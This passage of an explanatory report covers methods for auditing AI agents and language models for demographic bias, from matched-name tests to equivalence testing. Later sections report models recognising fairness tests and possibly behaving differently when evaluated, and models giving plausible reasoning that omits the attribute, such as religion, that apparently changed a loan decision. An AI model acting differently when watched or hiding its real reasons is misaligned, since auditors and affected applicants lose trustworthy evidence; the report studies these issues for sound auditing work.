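In a test on online comments, BAFA needed 144 queries on average to estimate the gap to within 0.02, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model in that test to be severely biased, with a gap of about 0.14. In a second test, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and real biographies, BAFA needed 340 queries and ordinary sampling needed 1,748. When an error of 0.05 was acceptable, the difference shrank, with BAFA needing 148 queries and ordinary sampling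 212. The true gaps in the second test were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate that could be off by 0.05 could not show whether there was a gap at all.

BAFA also requires the auditor to know each person's group and the correct answer for every text, so it cannot replace missing demographic records. Applying it to a whole agent would be harder, because the small models would have to imitate the result of a many-step search and each query would be a complete run of the agent. But because such runs are expensive, a method that needed only a few hundred of them would be especially useful for repeating an audit after each update.

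## Testing agents with matched applications

In a matched test, an outside auditor submits the same case to a model several times and changes only a signal of group membership, such as the name. If the answers differ systematically, the signal must be the cause. Real records never show the same person applying once as a man and once as a woman, so anyone who works from them has to estimate how much of a gap between groups comes from differences in qualifications. Social scientists developed matched tests decades ago to study employers, and their results are the natural baseline for AI agents.

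### Invented applicants and real employers

British researchers were sending employers matched applications by 1970. In the United States, several teams sent pairs of trained actors, one white and one from a minority, to real job interviews. Written applications from fictitious people avoid two problems with using actors. The two actors still differed in many ways, however carefully the researchers matched them, and they knew the purpose of the study.

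In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented CVs. Most employers received four, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, the researchers randomly gave one CV a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Employers called back 9.65% of the white-named applicants and 6.45% of the Black-named ones, an impact ratio of 0.67. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger CV raised the rate for white-named applicants from 8.5% to 10.8%, but the increase for Black-named applicants, from 6.2% to 6.7%, was not statistically significant.

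In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of white-named applicants and 23.0% of Black-named ones within 30 days. The impact ratio is 0.92, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is larger than the 1.6 that Gao and colleagues quoted for this experiment, and about equal to the gap they found for GPT-3.5-turbo.

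Companies varied widely around this average. The most discriminatory fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that applicants with Black-sounding names lost. Men and women did equally well overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Agents may differ in the same way, so an employer needs results for the agent it uses rather than an average over several.

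These figures describe companies, some of which may have screened applications with software. Kline and colleagues found that the gaps varied little between the outside firms that ran the hiring websites, which suggests that screening software did not cause the differences between companies. The experiments also stop at the first contact, so they don't show whom the employers hired.

### What a name can and cannot signal

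A name is useful only if people or models associate it with a group. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were much more common among one race than the other in Massachusetts birth records, then asked 30 people in public places in Chicago about each one. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not associate with Black people.

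Even a name chosen to signal race suggests other things about a person. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked 30 names for their test of language models by showing them to ten volunteers. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also made other assumptions. They assumed a lower social class in 56% of ratings for Black names and in none for white names, and they assumed the person was born abroad in 95% of ratings for Hispanic names. If a model marks down applicants with Hispanic names, it may be reacting to their supposed immigration status.

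Some evidence suggests that race matters more to employers than class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little connection between a first name's callback rate and the typical education of mothers who chose it. Kline and colleagues found no significant differences in callback rates between first names associated with the same race and sex. We can't infer from either result how a language model responds, because it may have learned associations with individual names that no recruiter has.

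Researchers also have to keep group signals out of the rest of the case. Morla and colleagues screened their profiles for words that revealed sex or age. In a study of everyday choices, Alexander and colleagues had two people read each scenario without knowing which trait it tested. The team reviewed any scenario whose trait both readers guessed, and removed 26 that gave the trait away. Such checks are more important when the cases are generated automatically. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* describes a 2026 method in which a language model writes a neutral CV and then adds the group signal, and warns that this second step could introduce stereotypes.

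A more basic limit is that matched tests are good at detecting disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact. An agent that rejects everyone with a career break gives the same answer whether the CV belongs to Emily or Greg, so a matched test finds no difference, although the rule burdens women. To find disparate impact, an auditor needs to know how real applicants differ and what happened to them. Names are also no help in testing for age or disability bias, so the auditor must state or imply those traits in some other way.

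### Comparing the answers

Researchers can match applications more closely when testing a language model than when testing an employer. An employer would notice the same CV arriving under two names, so earlier researchers used different CVs and relied on large numbers to even out the differences. A model that handles each request separately has no memory of the first version when it receives the second, so researchers can send it the same CV with only the name changed.

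Auditors compare the answers in four main ways:

- the flip rate is the share of matched cases in which changing the group signal changes the decision;
- the score difference is how far the scores for the same case move;
- the gap in action rates is the difference between groups in how often the agent takes an action, such as inviting someone;
- the gap in information requests is the difference in how often the agent asks for more evidence before deciding.

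Morla and colleagues took the first two from *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), a study of software that grades call-centre staff. Scores can reveal a shift too small to change any decision. Information requests matter because an agent could invite men and women equally often but demand a reference only from the women.

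To measure bias, an auditor needs to know the direction of the flips as well as their rate. Suppose the auditor submits 2,500 applications to an agent, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. In 150 pairs the agent invites only the man, and in 100 it invites only the woman. The flip rate is 250/2,500, or 10%, and the net gap is 50/2,500, or 2 percentage points in favour of men.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the net gap. It ignores the 2,250 pairs that received the same answer twice, because they favour neither sex. If the name made no difference, each of the 250 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ flips one way and $c$ the other, the test statistic is

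$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(150-100)^2}{250} = 10$$

Chance alone would produce a value this high about 0.2% of the time ($p \approx 0.002$), so the gap is very probably real.

Matching makes the test much more sensitive. If the agent invited 500 of the men and 450 of the women, the ordinary comparison of two selection rates would give a $z$ of 1.8, just short of significance, because it allows for differences between applicants that the matched design has removed. But the calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 2,500 pairs from a few CVs, the result might hold only for those CVs.

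Bertrand and Mullainathan's results have a similar structure. Employers treated applicants of the two races equally for 1,166 adverts, usually by calling none of them. They favoured applicants with white-sounding names for 111 adverts and those with Black-sounding names for 46, which would give a $\chi^2$ of about 27.

### When most flips are noise

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), a study of emergency medicine, shows how misleading the flip rate can be by itself. The researchers took 9,346 cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department and made a second version of each, changing the patient's gender and invented first name. Five language models assigned every version an urgency level from 1 to 5. The researchers then repeated the test without the name, age and gender. In the table, the net effect is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share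 in which the man did, calculated from the published flip rates and ratios.

| Model | Flip rate | Net effect, in percentage points | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 4.4 against women | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.7 against women | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 0.5 against women (not significant) | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.5 against men (not significant) | 13.5% |
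| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 1.8 against men | 63.5% |

Nemotron had by far the highest flip rate, but its flips went in each direction almost equally often. DeepSeek had an ordinary flip rate and the strongest bias. For chest pain, it gave the less urgent level to the woman in 91 pairs and to the man in 10.

The last column shows the results after the researchers removed everything that distinguished the two versions of a case. The model was then in effect reading the same text twice, so any remaining flips should be noise. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still flipped about as often as before, or more often, so their flip rates are not evidence that they respond to gender. DeepSeek's bias appears only in the direction of its flips, which were evenly split once gender was removed. Another check supports this reading: when the researchers replaced a patient's name with another name of the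 same gender and race, DeepSeek still changed 9.9% of its answers, with no clear direction.

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation, and concluded that all five models exceeded that threshold. But they measured random variation directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeated cases. The comparison in the table is less precise, because leaving out the patient's age may make a case harder to judge and so increase random variation. Even so, a 5% threshold looks far too low for three of the models. The models also saw only short written summaries, while a triage nurse sees the patient.

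### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues used AgentFairBench to test whether bias changes as a model behaves more like an agent. The benchmark covers three tasks. In hiring, the model decides whether to advance a candidate and gives a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approves or rejects a loan and chooses one of five interest-rate tiers. In triage, it decides whether to escalate a patient's case and sets a level of urgency. The researchers used 24 short profiles for hiring and 12 for each of the other tasks. They gave every profile six names, one for each combination of three races (white, Black and Hispanic) and two sexes.

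The model decided each case under five conditions. In the direct condition, the researchers told it only to decide. In the reasoning condition, they asked it to think step by step first. In the simulated panel, it imagined a debate between an advocate and a sceptic and reached a consensus. In the information-request condition, it could ask for one more piece of evidence, such as a reference check, before giving a provisional decision. The control condition used an instruction about as long as the reasoning one but did not ask the model to reason, so the researchers could tell whether any effect came from the longer prompt alone.

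The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B. The results cover every task and condition for Haiku and Llama, but only the direct and panel conditions in hiring for Sonnet and Fable, giving 34 combinations of model, task and condition. They sent the same inputs two or three times to measure noise and found a lot of it. Haiku gave the same score to an identical input only 35% of the time.

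Each of the five conditions was a single request to the model with a different instruction, not a real multi-step process. One model imagined both members of the panel, and nobody supplied the information it requested. The benchmark therefore tests the kind of decisions an agent makes, but it does not test an agent in the sense of a model that uses tools.

### Why six groups seem to differ when they don't

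An earlier draft of the AgentFairBench paper contained a mistake that other auditors could easily make. The researchers calculated the range of the six scores for each profile (the highest minus the lowest) and averaged it across profiles. This average was about 2.4 times the average difference between two runs of the same input, which they interpreted as substantial bias. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six numbers with two, because the range of six scores tends to be larger than the difference between two even without bias.

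The more draws there are, the further apart the extremes tend to be. If someone rolls two dice, the numbers differ by about 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six dice are usually much further apart. To calculate the effect, take any point $x$ on the score scale. It lies between the lowest and highest of $k$ scores unless all of them fall on the same side of it. If $F(x)$ is the probability that one score falls below $x$, then all $k$ fall below it with probability $F(x)^k$ and all fall above it with probability $(1-F(x))^k$. Adding up the chance of being between the extremes over the whole scale gives the expected range:

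$$E[R_k] = \int \left[1 - F(x)^k - (1-F(x))^k\right] dx$$

If noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected range is $1.128\sigma$ for two scores and $2.534\sigma$ for six, which is 2.25 times as large, even if the model ignores the names. The draft's figure of 2.4 is only about 1.07 times that ratio, so the difference in the number of scores explains almost all of the apparent bias.

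Decisions have the same problem if an auditor counts a flip whenever the six answers are not all the same. Suppose a model invites a borderline candidate half of the time, whatever the name. Two runs would disagree 50% of the time, but six runs would include at least one disagreement 31 times in 32, for a flip rate of 97%. Comparing groups two at a time avoids this inflation.

For scores, the solution is to compare the range across the six groups with the range that noise alone would produce across six scores. Morla and colleagues estimated this noise from the repeated runs, separately for each profile, because a model may score one candidate consistently and another erratically. In a wider set of 40 results, the correction reduced the number above the noise floor from 32 to 10. Most of those 10 came from cases in which Llama's scores were almost identical between runs. Dividing by almost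 no noise produces huge ratios that mean little, including one of 17.

### Testing for a consistent order

A small bias may barely widen the range of a model's scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 6 points from noise alone, and the model always deducts 2 points for one group. The highest and lowest of the six scores for a profile will still be about 15 points apart on average, almost the same as without the deduction. But over many profiles, that group's average score will be about 2 points lower than the others'.

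Morla and colleagues used a randomization test to detect this. If names make no difference, every way of assigning a profile's six scores to the six groups is equally likely. The test shuffles the group labels within each profile, recalculates each group's average across all profiles, and records the gap between the highest and lowest averages. It repeats this 10,000 times. If the real gap is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

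The test needs no assumption about the shape of the noise. Shuffling labels within each profile also keeps a strong candidate from distorting the result, since all six groups share that candidate. The average range would be useless as the measure here, because shuffling the labels doesn't change any profile's highest and lowest scores.

The table shows every result that passed one of the two tests. The second column is the observed range divided by the range expected from noise, with a 95% interval. The $p$-values for a consistent order are corrected for testing 34 combinations.

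| Model, task and condition | Range compared with noise | $p$ for a consistent order | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 (0.86 to 1.09) | 0.003 | 0.77 |
| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.88) | 0.005 | 0.97 |
| Fable, hiring, panel | 0.99 (0.88 to 1.15) | 0.011 | 0.94 |
| Sonnet, hiring, panel | 0.90 (0.77 to 1.12) | 0.042 | 0.88 |
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 (1.46 to 3.17) | 0.67 | 0.94 |
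| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 (1.22 to 13.83) | 1.00 | 0.86 |

No result passed both tests. In the last two rows, the scores were further apart than noise would predict, but no group was consistently ahead. Llama's noise also varied so much between profiles in those rows that the ratios are unreliable. The first four rows are better evidence of bias, because the groups kept a consistent order even though their scores were no further apart than noise would predict.

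### Small effects against white men's names

In all four of those results, white men's names scored lowest, but the highest and lowest group averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The differences between groups had a standard deviation 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, so a candidate's score depended more on random variation between runs than on the name.

In its direct decisions, Sonnet advanced 50.0% of candidates with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The resulting impact ratio of 0.77 was the only one below 0.8 among the 34 combinations. But each group had only 48 decisions, so the gap amounts to seven decisions.

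The direction of this bias matches many other tests of recent models and is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, but the finding is not yet secure. Haiku, the Anthropic model with the most data, showed no significant bias. Its two results closest to significance went in different directions, and the larger, a gap of 4.5 points in the reasoning condition, had Black men's names lowest. Each group also had only five names, so a few unusual ones could affect its average. White men's names included Geoffrey Schroeder, which the volunteers found the hardest of all the names to pronounce. When the researchers excluded all applicants named Schroeder, white men's names were still lowest in three of the four results.

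Morla and colleagues added half of the hiring profiles after collecting results for the first half, which let them roughly check the direction of the effect. White men's names came last in both halves, and the researchers put the probability of this happening by chance at 2.8% (1/6 × 1/6). That would be right if they had predicted beforehand which group would come last. If they singled out white men because of the first half's results, the probability of the second half matching by chance was 1 in 6, which is much weaker support.

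The study did not support the prediction that bias grows as prompts become more elaborate. The range relative to noise did not rise steadily from the direct condition to the information request in any task, and the longer control prompt made no clear difference. The rate of requests for information also did not differ significantly between groups. In hiring, Haiku asked for more evidence about 16.7% of candidates with Black women's names and 10.0% of those with white men's names, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

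These null results are stronger evidence against large biases than against small ones. If a model shifted one group's scores by 0.8 standard deviations of noise, the randomization test would detect it 98% of the time in hiring and 92% of the time in the other tasks. For a shift of 0.5, those figures fall to 66% and 48%. The researchers recommend using 36 profiles with three runs each to detect the smaller shift reliably.

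The lending and triage results have further weaknesses. Haiku approved 94% of the loan applications designed to be borderline, which left little room for a name to change the decision. Llama approved 56% of them and still showed no consistent order, so its result is more informative. A clinician who reviewed the triage profiles objected that triage ranks patients by urgency and does not turn anyone away, so a yes-or-no decision doesn't reflect the real task.

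### Replaying one step of an agent

Testing an actual agent is harder, because a name can influence several steps. Sending the whole agent two versions of an application shows whether the final outcome changes, but not where the difference arose. Morla and colleagues define a way to find out, called component replay. The auditor records a run, returns to one step, changes only the group signal in what the agent saw at that point, and runs the step again. For a component $c$, the disparity is

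$$\Delta_c = E[\delta(a_g, a_{g_0})]$$

Here $a_g$ is the agent's action when the signal indicates group $g$, and $a_{g_0}$ is its action for a reference group. The function $\delta$ measures how much the two actions differ, for example as 1 if the decision flips and 0 otherwise, and $E$ is the average over many cases.

In the payroll search, the agent chose 60 of 240 profiles to contact. An auditor who had saved the profiles could swap the men's and women's names, change nothing else, and let the agent choose again. The auditor would also need to repeat the step with the original names. If eight of the 60 choices change after the swap and seven change without it, most of the change is noise. The auditor would then check whether a man's name consistently helps a profile, and could do the same for the screening step. Evidence about a single step could also help a US plaintiff identify the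 practice behind a disparity.

AgentFairBench applies this idea only to complete decisions, because each of its conditions is a single request with no separate steps to replay. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), which reuses its profiles, includes conditions in which models give their decisions by calling a software tool. This is closer to how an agent records a decision, but the model still judges a case already prepared for it.

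Replay, like the agent's log, leaves out anyone the search missed. The auditor must change the name everywhere it appears, including in e-mail addresses and the agent's notes. The auditor also can't simply add together the effects of separate steps, because if changing the name stops the agent from contacting someone, that person never reaches the later steps.

Matched applications are hardest to use when the agent deals with other people. If it writes a warmer message to Greg than to Emily, the real Greg may send a fuller reply, and the agent will then judge him on better information. An auditor who reuses the recorded reply for both names will miss this effect. Having a language model write a new reply for each name can capture it, but the audit then tests that model's assumptions about Greg and Emily as well as the agent's.

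## How the design of a test changes its verdict

Even careful matched tests of the same model can give opposite results. GPT-3.5, for example, gave Black men lower scores in the experiment by An and colleagues but rated Black applicants above white ones in the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues. To find out why, researchers have to change one feature of a test at a time.

An obvious feature to vary is whether the evaluator sees one candidate or several, because this affects human judgements. Harvard Kennedy School's *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* describes an experiment, published in 2016, in which participants playing employers hired someone for a maths or verbal task. When they saw one candidate at a time, they favoured men for the maths task and women for the verbal task. When they saw a man and a woman together, the gender gap disappeared and they chose by past performance. Models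 may instead show a larger gender gap when they compare candidates. Rozado cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when choosing between two CVs but came closer to parity when they assessed each CV alone.

### Opposite results from the same models

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how format affects models' judgements of requests for charitable aid. Lukk wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using 1.3 million real GoFundMe campaigns as a guide, and varied the names on each appeal to signal four races and two sexes. Fourteen models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked small bundles by priority, and divided $10,000 among the people in a bundle. The table compares each group with white claimants, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers favour the group.

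| Group | Rating alone, in points | Ranking side by side, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

The same models therefore favoured minority claimants in one format but penalised Asian claimants in the other. The second format also showed a penalty for Hispanic claimants, but this could be due to chance. The effects are small, since an average fall of 0.067 places is equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

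Test format can't explain all of the disagreement between earlier audits. Among those in Lukk's survey that rated candidates one at a time, several found penalties for women or minorities and others found advantages.

Lukk also varied how obvious the test was. In a transparent bundle, the appeals were identical except for the names. In a disguised bundle, each person had a different story, and Lukk rotated names and stories across bundles so that no group always had the better story. The typical model always divided money equally in transparent bundles, but in disguised bundles it did so in only 2% of the comparisons by race and 28% of those by gender. The average gap between racial groups rose from $36 to $121.

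Some of that rise may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so chance differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. They disappear only when a model splits the money equally. If the amounts varied for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of $500, chance alone would produce gaps of about $50 between groups of 120 claimants.

Lukk suggests that the models split the money equally because they detected a bias test. In support of this, the models rarely split it equally when otherwise identical people needed help for different reasons, such as a layoff or a drinking problem. But the reason someone needs help is arguably relevant to a decision about aid. A better comparison would vary something as irrelevant as race, such as a hobby.

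### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and also tested whether the reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. For each domain, they took 12 of the short AgentFairBench profiles and gave every profile the 40 names Lukk had used. Five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated single applications, gave yes-or-no answers on them, and ranked bundles of four. The researchers sent 40,726 requests in total.

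The applications came in four kinds of bundle. Transparent bundles contained one application under four names, one for each race. A second kind also repeated one application, but the names came from a single group and only a hobby or neighbourhood varied. Disguised bundles combined names of different races with applications of different quality. Placebo bundles looked like disguised ones, but all four names came from the same race and sex. The researchers divided these names into arbitrary groups, so any gap between the groups was a false alarm.

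Vohra and Ravikiran's main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the difference between Black and white job applicants changed direction between rating and ranking. It did not. The gap between the two formats was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. They also planned 36 comparisons across four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female), three domains and three formats. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

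A small advantage in ratings for Black applicants is still a reasonable reading of the data. They received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, about half the advantage that Lukk reported for Black claimants. On its own, the lending result would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time, but among 36 tests a lone result had to fall below about 0.14% to count as significant.

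For yes-or-no decisions in hiring, the gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. The narrow interval suggests that almost every application got the same answer whichever name was on it. The result is therefore reassuring about clear cases but provides little evidence about borderline candidates, whom a small bias would affect most.

### When a null result rules something out

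A non-significant result can mean that any gap is too small to matter, or that the test was too weak to find it. An equivalence test can tell these apart. As Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain, the researcher chooses a margin $\Delta$ within which a gap would be negligible, then tests whether the data rule out larger gaps in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the margin:

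$$-\Delta < d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \Delta$$

Here $d$ is the estimated gap and SE is its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends choosing the margin in advance, since a researcher who has seen the results could pick a margin that fits them. As their margins, Vohra and Ravikiran used effects that Lukk had published, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. The table shows Vohra and Ravikiran's comparisons of Black and white job applicants.

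| Outcome | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Margin | Published size ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | +0.047 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.090 | Yes, narrowly |
| Ranking, first 150 bundles | +0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 | 0.067 | No |
| Ranking, all 750 bundles | +0.008 | −0.04 to 0.05 | 0.067 | Yes |

The first 150 bundles were too few, so the researchers added 600 more after seeing the first result. Adding data this way can let researchers keep collecting until they get the answer they want, but here the 600 new bundles alone rule out a gap of 0.067.

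The ranking tests in lending and triage were not extended, and their standard errors were 0.047 and 0.083 places. The 90% intervals reach at least 0.077 and 0.137 places either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero could not have ruled out a penalty of 0.067 places in either domain.

In the hiring result, the margin of 0.067 comes from Lukk's finding about Asian claimants, but the extended test compares Black and white applicants, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian job applicants, the difference between rating and ranking was −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24, which is too wide to rule out the reversal in the one group where Lukk clearly found it.

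The researchers also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether their analysis could detect them. The analysis estimated a gap of 0.50 standard deviations at 0.48, and one of 0.25 at 0.19. Its estimates for gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were close to the true values, but their intervals included zero. Lukk's ranking penalty is about 0.06 standard deviations, so this check doesn't show that the analysis could detect an effect that small. The check also tests only the statistics, not whether the prompts would bring out any bias a model has.

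Finally, the researchers ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models. Like Lukk's, their estimates showed an advantage for Black claimants in rating and a penalty for Asian claimants in ranking, but neither was statistically significant. Something about the aid appeals may therefore produce the reversal, though the evidence is weak.

The ranking instructions also differed, since Lukk required a strict order while Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties. They suggest that forcing models to choose may explain part of the reversal. This is plausible for identical applications but less convincing for disguised bundles, where the Asian penalty in Lukk's data was slightly larger (0.075 places) and models almost never tried to give equal ranks.

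### Order and unequal applications

In the disguised bundles, being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18). This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference could be due to chance. Even if race had no effect, an audit that always listed the white applicant first would report a white advantage of about 0.11 places, which is larger than the penalty that started the debate.

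Sometimes the second candidate has the advantage. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four open-weight models to compare CVs whose qualifications they had deliberately altered. All four chose the stronger CV more often when it came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. In long lists, though, early places seem to help. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models choosing among 160 options concentrated on those near the front, and reversing the options' numbers did not remove the pattern. The options weren't job applicants, but an agent that reads 240 search results faces a similar task.

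The order of answer options can affect the answers even of models built specifically to make decisions. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested twelve models on questions with fixed answer options. Swapping two options changed between 0% and 73% of answers, depending on the model. The paper also describes conflicting audits of Jev, a commercial decision-making model. One audit, which covered Jev and another model, found that changing a pronoun shifted some verdicts. A second found no demographic effect in Jev, but attributed this to the model's preference for the first option and its frequent choice of "don't know". The paper attributes part of the disagreement to differences between the tests.

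Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false bias that came from their test design. When they reworded the rating instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to white applicants'. But their schedule assigned names to applications in a regular cycle, so each application kept getting names from the same part of the list, and weaker applications got Black names more often. When the researchers compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

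### When a model recognises the test

For a sample of requests, the researchers showed the model the same request again in a new session and asked what it was for. Some sessions offered five possible answers, including a test of fairness, and others let the model answer in its own words. The table shows how often models gave all four applications the same rank and how often they identified the request as a fairness test.

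| Applications in the bundle | Equal ranks | Fairness test, multiple choice | Fairness test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, names of different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names of different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The second row weakens Lukk's argument that equal treatment was a special response to race and gender, because the models also gave equal ranks to applications that differed only in a hobby. The instructions allowed ties, and giving the same application the same rank is correct. In the last row, models called 74% of placebo bundles fairness tests although these contained no demographic comparison, so listing that answer in the multiple-choice question probably prompted them to pick it.

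Other research confirms that models can often recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test record as more likely to be a test about 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The result again depended on the wording of the question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

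A transparent audit is weaker when the model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave differently at other times. If it has learned to treat groups equally in anything that resembles a bias test, a perfect score shows only that it passes such tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found evidence of this kind of shift in the pronouns six models used for a person with a physical trait, such as long hair. When a prompt mentioned gender or looked more like a test question, the models used "they" more and "he" less. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often altered or even reversed the measured bias. However, the models were fairly small, and choosing a pronoun is very different from making a hiring decision.

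A model that recognizes a fairness test isn't necessarily hiding a bias. In the experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran, identical applications and recognition of the test always occurred together, so nobody can tell which caused the ties. The disguised bundles are more informative because models rarely described them as fairness tests in their own words, and the results still showed no significant demographic effect.

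These results cover a narrow situation. Names were the only signal of group membership, the profiles were synthetic, and the prompts were a few sentences long and asked only for numbers. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, and only Gemini used a little in the main tests. When they switched it on for two other models, the rating advantage for Black job applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. An agent in real use may well reason before it decides, and its input may include a dialect or a career history as well as a name.

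### What a defensible audit contains

Each of these problems suggests a safeguard. An employer auditing the payroll agent would need all six of the following.

1. Several formats, including the one the agent really uses. Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, found that 200 answers to a single prompt template missed a model's average bias across 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points, while 200 answers spread over many templates missed it by less than 2. Their material was stereotypes, not decisions, but a yes-or-no hiring test can also hide changes in judgement. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, yet it still shortlisted the CV every time.

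2. A planted control of about the size the employer wants to detect. An analysis that finds only a gap of 0.5 standard deviations can't support a claim that there is no gap of 0.06.

3. A placebo, such as two sets of white men's names. If the audit finds a "bias" between them, it will also find false ones between real groups.

4. Balanced order and balanced applications. Every group should appear equally often in each place and with each application, including in any smaller sample that the auditor analyses separately.

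5. A stated detection limit and a margin chosen for its consequences. Tomek and colleagues note that drug regulators treat two medicines as equivalent if the 90% interval for their ratio lies between 0.80 and 1.25. The four-fifths rule uses the same lower limit but applies it to the estimate alone, so a small audit can pass by luck. For one of the seven steps of the payroll search, which needs a ratio of about 0.97, the margin at a 20% selection rate is only 0.6 percentage points. Precision is expensive. Judging by the standard errors in the lending and triage rankings, an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 0.067 places would take roughly 600 and 2,000 bundles, if there were truly no gap. Vohra and Ravikiran used 150 in each.

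6. A context like the agent's real work, because details of the context can themselves introduce a bias. The auditor should use the agent's own instructions, tools and reasoning settings, with a real job advert and applicants of varying quality. Returning the decision through a software tool made no clear difference in the tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, but their models never had to search for candidates or decide whom to contact.

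## Finding the reasons a model does not give

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, but an employer who reads it may not learn why an agent rejected someone, because a model can write a plausible justification for either verdict. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. In the rejection it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and in the approval it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not give religion as a reason in either explanation.

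Someone who read only one of these explanations would find nothing wrong with it. The pair doesn't prove that religion changed the decision, because the model's answers varied somewhat at random and it might have reached opposite verdicts on the same text. But the stated reason can't explain why the decisions differed, since it was identical in both files.

The problem also appears outside decisions about people. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, models asked two separate questions sometimes argued coherently that X was bigger than Y and then that Y was bigger than X. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only loosely correlated with bias in the answer, with correlations below 0.6.

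### A search for influences that nobody listed

In an ordinary matched test, the auditor must decide in advance which attribute to vary. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice to look for unstated biases, which they define by two conditions. First, changing the attribute flips decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, according to McNemar's test. Second, the model cites the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs. Dismissing the attribute as irrelevant counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not.

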